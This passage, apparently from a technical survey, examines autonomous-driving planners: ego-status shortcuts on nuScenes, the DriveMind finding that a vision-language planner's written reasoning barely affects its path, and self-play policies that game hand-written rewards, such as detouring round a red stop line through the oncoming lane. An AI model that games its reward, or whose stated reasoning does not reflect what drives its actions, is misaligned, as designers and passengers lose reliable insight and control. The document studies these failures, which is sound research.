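Extrapolation fails when something new happens. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking for a pedestrian at 2 metres per second squared, it ends up 1, 4 and 9 metres short of the constant-speed prediction after one, two and three seconds, which gives an ADE of 4.67 metres. But suppose only 5 scenes in 100 are like this, and a planner without cameras has an ADE of 0.30 metres in the other 95. Its average is 0.52 metres. A planner that brakes for the pedestrian might have an ADE of 0.50 metres in those five scenes and 0.55 in the rest, because it is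 slightly less precise on empty roads. Its average is 0.55 metres, so it ranks lower.

### The nuScenes results of 2023

Something similar happened on nuScenes, then the usual open-loop test for end-to-end models. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The network had an ADE of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, the larger version of the VAD model, which received camera images as well as ego status.

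The small network had slightly more collisions (0.19% compared with 0.14%), but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision measure was also unreliable because it divided the road into half-metre squares, a grid so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human drives as collisions although nobody had hit anything.

The command leaked some of the answer, because it was "left" if the human driver ended up more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds, which a real navigation system cannot know. Even without the command, the network's ADE was only 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues call their model an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

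In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past path, since a human driver had produced it. They also measured how much ego status helped two camera-based planners, VAD-Base and UniAD. UniAD is another end-to-end model that detects objects and maps the road before it plans.

| Planner | ADE (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge collisions (%) |
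|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Small network, ego status only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD-Base, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base, cameras and ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

With cameras alone, both models had a larger ADE than a baseline that keeps the car at its current speed. With ego status added, they did about as well as a network with no camera input. The cameras helped more clearly on the measure in the last column, which Li and colleagues introduced to detect planned paths that run into the edge of the road.

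They then changed the inputs of the finished VAD-Base model. Blanking every camera image reduced its object-detection score from 45.5 to zero but raised its ADE only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With the images intact, halving the speed input raised the ADE to 3.19 metres, and setting the speed to zero raised the ADE to 6.16 metres, about twice the increase. The length of the planned path was therefore roughly proportional to the speed input, as in constant-speed extrapolation.

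The blank images are better evidence than the false speed, because a planner can legitimately respond strongly to a change in its reported speed. A careful driver who suddenly lost sight of the road would slow down, which would produce a large ADE, but VAD-Base evidently carried on. The images did have some influence, since road-edge collisions rose from 2.47% to 3.71% without them.

Choosing between planners by ADE can favour the one that collides more often. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to map the road as well, its ADE rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its road-edge collisions fell from 4.26% to 2.60% and its collisions in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%.

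Some newer models have the same dependence on ego status. *PixelPilot* (2026) compares three VLAs with either the images or the ego status removed. OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA had much lower errors with ego status alone than with images alone. PixelPilot, which plans first and converts the plan into three-dimensional coordinates in a separate step, had an error of 0.71 metres with images alone and 0.90 metres with ego status alone. So a model's dependence on ego status comes partly from its design.

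### DriveMind: removing the images, the reasoning and the text

A VLA could in principle avoid the shortcut by describing the scene before it plans. Song and colleagues tested this with DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan. Each sample combines images from eight cameras with a text prompt that gives the car's current motion, its path over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. The model has to write an analysis of the scene and a driving decision, then the path for the next three seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the analyses and decisions used for training. It had access to the future path when it wrote each decision, but was instructed to word the decision as a prediction.

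Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model several times, leaving out different parts of the data. They tested each version on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the figures below are for three-second plans.

| What training left out | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
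| Nothing | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| Reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 | 2.55 |
| Reasoning and images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 | 2.45 |
| Past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 | 5.09 |
| Past path and current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 | 5.27 |
| Past path, current motion and route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 | 6.58 |

The text-only planner matched or slightly beat the full model on every metric except collisions. Removing the reasoning changed little, while removing the text about the car's motion and route lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. That score is coarse because it mainly depends on whether errors stay below generous limits, such as 8 metres for the ADE, but the ADE itself shows the same pattern. Another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, also scored slightly higher when trained on text alone (93.03) than with images and reasoning (92.22).

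The text-only planner scored slightly higher than the full model even in scenarios where the car was waiting for pedestrians to cross, with an open-loop score of 90.81 compared with 90.14. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian will often still be stopped a few seconds later, so its current speed already indicates how the human driver responded. This is the copycat problem again, with the past action supplied as text. Text mattered more in harder scenarios. Removing all the text about motion and route lowered the score by 18.50 points in simple scenarios and by 47.16 in hard ones, such as turns and lane changes.

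Reinforcement learning did not remove this dependence. Song and colleagues used a group-relative method, which compares several answers to the same prompt, with a reward mainly for staying close to the recorded positions and speeds. Applying it directly to the original model raised the open-loop score from 31.50 to 77.84. Without the text about motion and route, the score after reinforcement learning was 27.84 and the collision rate was 20.41%, about twice that of the untrained model, but the closed-loop score improved from 36.99 to 55.44. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered both scores for the full DriveMind model.

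These runs are a weak test of what RL could achieve, because rewarding a model for matching the recorded path doesn't encourage it to use the images any more than imitation learning does. In another run, Song and colleagues added a reward for mentioning relevant traffic lights, signs and nearby road users. The model learned to mention most of them, but false speed information still affected it about as much.

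### Attention and false speeds

Song and colleagues also looked inside the RL-trained version of the full model. When a transformer produces a piece of output, it gives each earlier piece of text or image an attention weight, which controls how much information it draws from there. They calculated the share for each source:

G = attention to the source / attention to everything earlier

While the model generated its path, its final layer put 1.82% of its attention on the images, 26.97% on the text about motion and route, and 19.37% on the reasoning. While it generated the reasoning, 11.52% went to the images, so they seem to have contributed more to the reasoning than to the path. The 19.37% share for the reasoning fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". But attention is weak evidence either way, because a network can attend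 to something that doesn't change its output.

A more direct test was to give the model a false sideways speed, equal to a fraction δ of its forward speed v, and see how far the end of the planned path moved. The result, averaged over 300 scenarios, is a ratio:

RID = (distance the endpoint moved) / (δ · v · T)

T is the length of the plan in seconds. At 10 metres per second with δ = 0.1 and T = 3, the false speed would move the car 3 metres sideways. A ratio of 0 would mean that the false speed did not move the endpoint, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it moved the endpoint exactly as far as extrapolation predicts.

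With δ = 0.02, the endpoint moved by 0.55 metres on average and the ratio was 1.00. With δ = 0.1, it moved by 5.89 metres and the ratio was 2.17. Cars hardly ever slide sideways at a tenth of their forward speed, so part of the larger reaction may be ordinary failure on a strange input. The reaction to the 2% offset is harder to explain this way, because offsets of that size occur in normal driving. The car in the bend at the start of this section had a sideways speed of nearly 3% of its forward speed.

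Song and colleagues then mirrored the past path but left the images unchanged, so a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. In every case they inspected, the stated reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre, but the planned path went the wrong way.

### The decoupling hypothesis

Song and colleagues propose that training produces reasoning as a by-product and that this reasoning does not cause the planned path. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. If they are right, a passenger or investigator who reads the reasoning learns little about why the car moved as it did.

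The study's main evidence compares separately trained models. It shows that a model can get the same scores without images or reasoning, but a model trained with them might still use them. A 2026 revision therefore added tests on a single trained model. The unaltered model had an open-loop score of 92.56. It scored 92.36 when the images were replaced with a contradictory scene, and 92.39 when its stated decision was replaced with an incompatible one. The paper reports only the scores for these tests, and a path can shift by a few metres without affecting the open-loop score.

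The hypothesis may also be too general. In most nuPlan scenes, the model's inputs already reveal the path, so the reasoning it writes from them has little to add. The reasoning might matter more in scenes where the car's past motion is misleading, and the DriveMind results don't rule that out. They do show that a model can describe a scene fluently and accurately even when the description has very little effect on the path it plans.

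### How far harder scenes help

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings that removes easy scenes, which can hide the shortcut. A planner sees the sensor data once and commits to a four-second path, which a simulation then scores for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *NAVSIM* discards every scene in which a car with constant speed and direction scored above 80%. It also discards scenes in which the human driver scored below 80%, since these probably contained labelling errors. This filtering lowered the constant-speed car's average from 79% to 22% and raised the human average from 91% to 95%. *NAVSIM* also derives the turn command from the road map instead of the human's future path, so the command doesn't leak that path to the planner as it does in nuScenes.

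On the filtered test set, a planner needs sensor input to score well. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.664 for a network with only ego status, 0.839 for TransFuser with its cameras and laser scanner, and 0.835 for a camera-only version. In Dauner and colleagues' own results, the largest difference in safety was in staying on the road, which the network without sensors did in 77.3% of scenes and TransFuser in 92.8%. They avoided at-fault collisions in 93.0% and 97.7% of scenes, respectively.

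TransFuser also depended much less on its speed input than VAD-Base did. Three training runs with the full ego status scored between 83.3 and 84.4, and a version trained without speed and acceleration scored 81.8. That version could have learned during training to estimate its speed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a planner can use ego status without depending on it for most of its performance.

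Even after filtering, a planner that cannot see scores about two thirds of the maximum on NAVSIM. The filter removes scenes that a planner can solve by holding a constant speed, but a trained network can also extrapolate a turn or braking manoeuvre that the human driver has already begun. Because the planner commits to a single path, the test also does not show how it would respond if a pedestrian stepped out a second later.

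### A weak test or a wrong objective?

The small networks on nuScenes have no camera input. If one of them drove into a pedestrian, the missing input would be enough to explain it, without supposing that the network had learned the wrong objective. Their high scores show that a good ADE on nuScenes does not establish that a planner responds to the scene.

A planner that receives images but follows its own past motion when the scene calls for something else is a better candidate for having a wrong objective. The mirrored-path experiment comes closest to showing this. The past path conflicted with the scene, and the planned path followed the past path even though the text still described the scene correctly. The blank-image experiment is less clear because VAD-Base had no visible scene to follow. Both experiments used falsified inputs, so stronger evidence would come from closed-loop tests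 with accurate inputs and a changing situation, such as a light turning red in front of a car that has been moving steadily.

A weak test and a wrong objective can also have the same cause. Most of the driving in nuScenes is straight, in both the training and test data. A planner that mostly continues its current motion is therefore nearly right in most training moments, so training does little to move it away from that proxy objective, and a test on similar scenes won't reveal the fault. Harder test scenes can expose such a planner, but correcting it requires a change in training. NAVSIM filters its training and test scenes the same way, which may partly explain why TransFuser depended less on speed there.

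The right correction depends on where the visual information is lost. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) notes that earlier work on the ego-status shortcut does not establish whether the information is missing from the network or present but not affecting the path. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that both can happen. VAD-Base detected objects about equally well whether or not its planner received ego status, so better detection alone would probably not have made its planner use the images. But when they gave ego status to their own simple planner, its image features became concentrated around and often behind the car instead of on the road ahead. They concluded that it had learned almost nothing useful from the cameras, so that planner would first have to learn to extract useful information from the images.

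## Reward hacking and emergent behaviour in self-play

A policy trained by self-play drives among copies of itself in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. It has no human path to match, so it can't score well just by continuing a human driver's motion. Its faults therefore come mainly from differences between the reward the designers wrote and the driving they wanted.

### A world of copies

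The main example is Gigaflow, a simulator and driving policy from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. Every world uses one of eight synthetic town maps, which the simulator stretches, shears or flips at random. Each road user has to reach a random destination, often through a few waypoints.

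The policy's input lists the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, points along the lanes and road edges, and the state of nearby traffic lights. It does not include camera images or where the other road users are going. Every 0.3 seconds the policy picks one of 12 combinations of speeding up, slowing down and turning. A single small network makes this choice for every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, so it learns from all of their experience. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

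Training maximizes a discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

This is the earlier formula for reinforcement learning (RL) with a discount factor γ added. γ is slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Gigaflow uses 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a reward ten seconds away keeps about 97% of its value. Cornelisse and colleagues used 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds in PufferDrive, another self-play simulator, where the same reward keeps only 37%.

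Discounting gives a policy an incentive not to wait, because waiting postpones every later reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected this to cause problems at traffic lights. They limited red lights in training to ten seconds so that a driver with a high red-light penalty would never gain by running one. They also switched off a small time penalty whenever the car stood still.

### Random weights and varied drivers

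Gigaflow's reward adds up nine terms, covering goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, red lights and time. Most terms have a weight that the simulator draws at random for each road user. For example, a collision at speed v (in metres per second) gives

R_collision = −(α + 0.1·v), with α drawn between 0 and 3

The most careful driver loses 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, while the most careless loses only 1. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point.

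The network receives the reward weights of the car it is driving but not those of the others. It therefore learns a range of driving styles and has to handle nearby cars whose styles it isn't given. Some of them run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also occasionally hides other vehicles from up to 5% of drivers and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

The developers choose the reward weights after training, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively without retraining. Lowering the red-light weight makes the car more likely to run red lights, so a red-light violation in self-play can be a behaviour the developers chose.

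Sisask and colleagues checked whether random weights produce different drivers in their system. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. One of the cars had such a low weight in 49% of collisions, while only about a fifth of pairs would be expected to include one. One careless driver raised the risk, and a careful partner made little difference.

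### What emerged in Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained cars take turns when two lanes merge, get through crowded roundabouts and make three-point turns to avoid an accident. The policy overtakes a scripted car that stops in front of it, and takes another route when the road is blocked 156 metres ahead. The policy learned these behaviours without human driving data or a separate search for the best plan.

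These skills appeared gradually. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

Some of the good driving was not strictly emergent, because the reward has terms for staying in lane, driving in the right direction and stopping at red lights. It has no term for merging in turn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward "minimalistic", whereas Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and consider the design labour-intensive. Both descriptions are fair, since the reward is short but its designers had to anticipate many ways of driving badly.

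The main result is an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

The comparison is weak evidence about safety on a real road. All the other drivers in this test were copies of the same policy with cautious weights. The cars moved exactly as commanded, and each car's observations showed vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which gave it a safety margin. The count also excludes traffic violations.

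Gigaflow collided more often among other kinds of traffic. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second recorded Waymo scenes in which simple rule-based drivers controlled the other cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all the collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the policy's car already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began, or a rule-based car swerved into its path.

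### The Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for real use in Tartu, Estonia. They trained in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and places 32 policy-controlled vehicles in an area 200 metres square, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. Traffic lights are off in half the episodes and change at random in the rest, holding each state for at most ten seconds.

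The reward has eight terms. In the table, C is a random weight, v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is its distance in metres from its preferred line in the lane, and α is the angle between the car and the lane's centreline. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

| Event | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | fixed |
| Hitting a vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
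| Crossing a red stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or turning too hard, per step | −C | 0 to 0.01 |
| Position in lane, per step | C(−d + 0.05/exp(d − 0.5)) | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Direction, per step | C(min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025(1 − 2∣α∣/π)) | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more, per step | 0.00025 · max(cos α, 0) | fixed |

The reward has no term for stop signs. The map marks stop and yield signs with the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield sign. They did not want the car to stop at a yield sign when nobody else was coming.

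They trained two networks, each with about a tenth of Gigaflow's weights. One used Deep Sets, a design similar to Gigaflow's, and the other used a transformer. Both performed worse than Gigaflow on the Waymo scenes and on CARLA, which scores a drive from 0 to 100 for making progress and following the rules.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard routes, score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
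| CARLA LAV routes, score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymo scenes, collision rate | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

In CARLA, the transformer policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by failing to finish routes and breaking traffic rules. On the Longest6 routes, it ran red lights about 70 times as often as Gigaflow did.

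Lack of skill probably explains part of the difference, though the traffic violations have other explanations. The transformer policy trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow, which also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway through a tight CARLA turn even though they had plenty of room to finish it.

### Red lights and stop signs

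Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the transformer policy's red-light violations and estimate that about 84% happened because the training simulator and CARLA apply different rules. The training simulator penalises the car if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. A single count of red-light violations would not distinguish those caused by this difference in rules from those caused by a wrong objective or a dangerous habit.

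The other 16% were cases of the reward hacking described in section 1, in which the policy used the oncoming lane to drive around the end of the stop line and entered the junction on red. It received no penalty because the reward measured whether it touched a red stop line, although the designers wanted to prevent it from entering on red.

Unlike the CoinRun agent in section 1, which ignored a correctly specified reward, this policy followed its reward as written. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red in any lane. This would close the gap in the reward, but it would need an exception for cars that entered on green and are still clearing the junction.

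They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was present or the car had no need to give way. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or beyond the line. In the other 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

The first group results from the designers' decision to treat stop signs as yield signs, so the policy behaved as intended. The dangerous cases are harder to classify, because the policy may have misjudged the other car, or it may have acted as if that car would give way, as a copy of itself often would.

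### Waiting, crossing or going round

The reward terms determine when driving round a stop line increases the total reward. Suppose a car arrives at a light that will stay red for ten more seconds. It has four waypoints left and will reach them 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds after it passes the light. All weights are at their maximum, as they were in the CARLA tests. Going round puts the car in the oncoming lane for two seconds, 3.5 metres from the centre of its own lane, and causes no delay. No other traffic is near. The calculation leaves out the small rewards for moving and staying aligned, which do not change how the options rank.

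The result also depends on the discount factor. With Cornelisse and colleagues' 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds, the four waypoints are worth this much at the moment the car passes the light:

V = 0.25 · (0.99⁵⁰ + 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁵⁰ + 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.33

Waiting ten seconds multiplies V by 0.99¹⁰⁰ and leaves 0.12. Crossing on red costs 1 point, for a total of −0.67.

The value of going round depends on which lane's centreline the simulator uses for the direction and position terms. If it uses the car's own lane, the car still points the right way and loses about 0.0087 per step for being off-centre, or 0.16 over 20 discounted steps, for a total value of 0.17. If it uses the oncoming lane, the car faces the wrong way and loses about 0.025 per step, or 0.46 over the same 20 steps, for a total of −0.12.

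| Choice | γ = 0.99 per 0.1 s | γ = 0.999 per 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Wait ten seconds | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Cross on red | −0.67 | −0.04 |
| Go round, direction taken from own lane | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Go round, direction taken from oncoming lane | −0.12 | 0.46 |

With the steeper discount, going round beats waiting if the simulator uses the car's own lane. It can also beat waiting under the stricter rule if the detour is short. Half a second in the oncoming lane incurs a penalty of about 0.12, which leaves 0.21. With Gigaflow's discount, waiting is best in every version. Sisask and colleagues were surprised that Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, since it seemed to model them in much the same way. The difference in discounts is one possible explanation.

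Random reward weights could also make wrong-way driving more widespread. The simulator gives half of all drivers a direction weight of 0.0025 or less, and penalises them less than 0.05 for two seconds of wrong-way driving. One network controls every driver, so a manoeuvre that earns these drivers more reward in training might persist in a car with strict weights. Drivers with a red-light weight below about 0.21 get more reward for crossing on red than for waiting, which is the kind of variety the random weights are meant to produce.

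### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask and colleagues also built test scenes on the Tartu map to see which rules the transformer policy had learned without a reward for them. It almost always moved into the correct lane before a turn. For right turns it usually changed lanes early and gradually, but for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning. A waypoint round the corner is easier to reach from the correct lane, so the policy probably learned this rule indirectly from the goal reward.

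The policy did not learn the legal rule of priority at junctions through self-play. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene, so the way its copies avoided each other had almost nothing to do with the legal rule.

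At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the policy stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Passing behind avoids a collision, but many pedestrians would find it alarming. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never hesitated or stepped back, so training gave the policy no incentive to allow for such behaviour. Pedestrians in Gigaflow react, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that they move by the same equations as cars. *SHRED* instead trains pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles together, with different movement and rewards for each.

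### The trouble with hand-written rewards

Knox and colleagues described several of these problems before Gigaflow. They reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and developed eight checks for a reward function. One is for loopholes that a policy can learn, such as the short stop line in Tartu, and another is for outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as failing to give way.

They first checked for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually helps instead of the outcome itself, and found it in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward encouraged staying near the centre of the lane, another encouraged overtaking, and a third penalized lane changes. Each can discourage good driving in some situation. The penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Shaping can also speed up training while lowering the best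 performance the policy can reach, so a designer may notice only the faster training.

Knox and colleagues advise designers to keep the true reward separate from any shaping and to use shaping methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged. They also warn against adjusting a reward by trial and error until the driving looks right. They argue that designers should instead use what they observe of a policy to improve how the reward measures outcomes. The proposed Tartu penalty for being in a junction on a red light would be such an improvement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* adds that good driving depends on the region and the weather, which a fixed set of reward terms may not reflect.

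Another check measures how much crash risk a reward accepts by finding the indifference point, the crash probability at which a risky choice and a safe one have the same expected reward. Published rewards did badly on this check when the safe choice was to stay parked (see Section 1).

The same method works for the Tartu reward. Suppose a car can pull out now, with probability p of an immediate collision at 10 metres per second, or wait five seconds for a safe gap. With the maximum weight, the collision costs 2 points and ends the drive. The choices are equal when

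(1 − p)·V − 2p = γⁿ·V, so p = (1 − γⁿ)·V / (V + 2)

where V is again the value of the four waypoints and γⁿ is the discount over five seconds. With γ = 0.99 per 0.1 seconds, V is 0.33, γⁿ is 0.605, and p comes to 5.6%. Even the most careful driver would accept a 1-in-18 chance of a crash to save five seconds. With Gigaflow's discount, p is 0.54%, or about 1 in 190. A commuter who took that risk once a day would crash about twice a year.

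These figures describe the trade-off the reward sets between waiting and colliding, not how often the cars crash. A skilled policy can usually avoid both, so the trade-off rarely matters. But when it is unclear whether a gap in traffic is safe, this reward favours going too often.

### Why copies and humans disagree

Knox and colleagues' advice to reward only outcomes has a drawback in traffic. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A reward for arriving without a crash is the same in either case, so self-play may settle on either habit. But if one of the drivers is a human who keeps right, the other car must also keep right to pass safely.

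Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that a driver also has to coordinate with others by following shared norms. A reward term for wrong-way driving can settle which side of the road to use, but the Tartu junctions show that smaller conventions, such as who goes first, can remain unsettled even with eight reward terms.

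Copies of a policy can also become too dependent on each other's cooperation. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both stopped in time but never moved again. Gigaflow's random weights and erratic drivers make such dependence less likely, but the policy doesn't learn from them what a human would do.

### A small amount of human data

Cornelisse and colleagues used human driving to settle what the reward leaves open. Their reward is simply 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained an imitation policy, the anchor τ, on a small set of human drives. They then trained the self-play policy π with a penalty for departing from it:

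L = L_RL + λ · E[ Σ_a τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a)) ]

L_RL is the usual RL training loss, and the sum runs over the possible actions a in a given situation. Suppose that at a junction the anchor waits with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. If the self-play policy waits with probability 0.1, the sum is 1.36. If it waits with probability 0.7, the sum is only 0.03. The weight λ is 0.075, so the policy can still depart from human habits when there is a strong reason to, such as avoiding a crash.

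The policies were tested on 10,000 Waymo scenes held out of training, in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements. At-fault collisions are those the policy caused.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
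| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. With three hours of data, the share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchor drove poorly on its own, so the improvement didn't come from just copying it.

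The anchor also made the policy drive more patiently. Self-play alone finished a drive in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for self-play with the anchor. The anchored policy kept larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the rush in self-play alone to discounting, which rewards earlier arrival, whereas human drivers want to arrive on time but do not try to arrive as early as possible.

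However, the policy left the road about twice as often with the anchor as without it, so the anchor partly replaced collisions with another kind of error. The at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8% in 200 especially difficult scenes. The replayed humans could not react to the car, so some collisions were unfairly counted against the policy, and the test does not show how real drivers would respond to it.

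*SPACeR* (2025) uses human data in a similar way, but relies on a large imitation-trained model to reward human-like driving during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues note that this model was trained on the full Waymo dataset of 500,000 scenes, whereas their 30 minutes of human data came from about 200 scenes.

### Self-play with cameras

All the self-play policies discussed so far receive exact positions instead of images, so they are not end-to-end driving models. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to camera images in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Learning directly from images with RL was too slow, so they divided training into three stages.

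Rowe and colleagues first trained a teacher by self-play on exact positions, following Gigaflow's method. A student network then drove every vehicle in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes. At each moment, the student learned to match the path the teacher would have taken from the same position. Finally, they retrained only the student's vision component so that real camera images produced the same internal features as the matching box drawings, leaving the planning component as it was after self-play.

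Rowe and colleagues compared the self-play model with the same network trained by imitation on human drives. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real street scenes, the self-play model scored 38.5 and the imitation model 35.7. The average speed at collision was 1.95 metres per second for self-play and 5.27 for imitation. In the most difficult scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the imitation model scored higher (32.5 compared with 21.6). They found that it tended to drive fast enough to outrun these cars, while the self-play model gave way and often got stuck.

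The NAVSIM-v2 benchmark scores how well a planner avoids at-fault collisions, with 100 as the best result. From ordinary starting positions, self-play scored 99.4 and imitation 98.8. From positions shifted away from the human's path, self-play scored 93.7 and imitation 90.2. One would expect self-play to help in the shifted positions, since it gives the policy far more practice at recovering from unusual positions.

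In a simpler network that proposes only one path, the self-play version scored 90.2 on avoiding collisions from ordinary positions, compared with 96.1 for imitation, but it was slightly ahead from shifted positions (80.4 and 79.0). The version that did better from both kinds of position proposes 64 paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score, so part of its safety may come from that choice.

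Another comparison separates the effect of self-play from that of closed-loop practice. Rowe and colleagues trained the single-path network in Gigapixel in three ways and tested each version in HUGSIM. The version trained only to imitate the teacher scored 18.6. Letting the student drive one car while the teacher corrected it raised the score to 30.1, and letting it drive every car raised it to 33.2. Most of the gain therefore came from closed-loop practice, and the rest from driving among copies of itself.

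*SHRED* describes another system, TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to an existing vision network. In both approaches, the policy still gets its driving experience in a simplified world. Gigapixel's boxes and lines include no debris, bad weather or unusual obstacles, so self-play there gives a policy no practice responding to them.

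## Planners trained to raise a benchmark score

Driving benchmarks calculate a score for any planned path, and several recent planners use such a score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), whereas the designers of the self-play systems wrote their own rewards. Because the same score is then used to train the planner and to evaluate it, a flaw in the score can change how the planner drives without showing up in the results.

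### The NAVSIM score

The main example is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) of NAVSIM, the benchmark from Section 3 in which a planner commits to a single four-second path. The path typically consists of eight positions half a second apart. A simulated controller steers a simple model of a car along it, while the other road users replay their recorded movements. The benchmark scores the motion of the simulated car:

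PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Part | How the benchmark calculates it |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable-area compliance) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover, from 0 to 1 |
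| TTC (time to collision) | 0 if the car would at any moment cause a collision within a second by keeping its speed and direction, otherwise 1 |
| C (comfort) | 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits, otherwise 0 |

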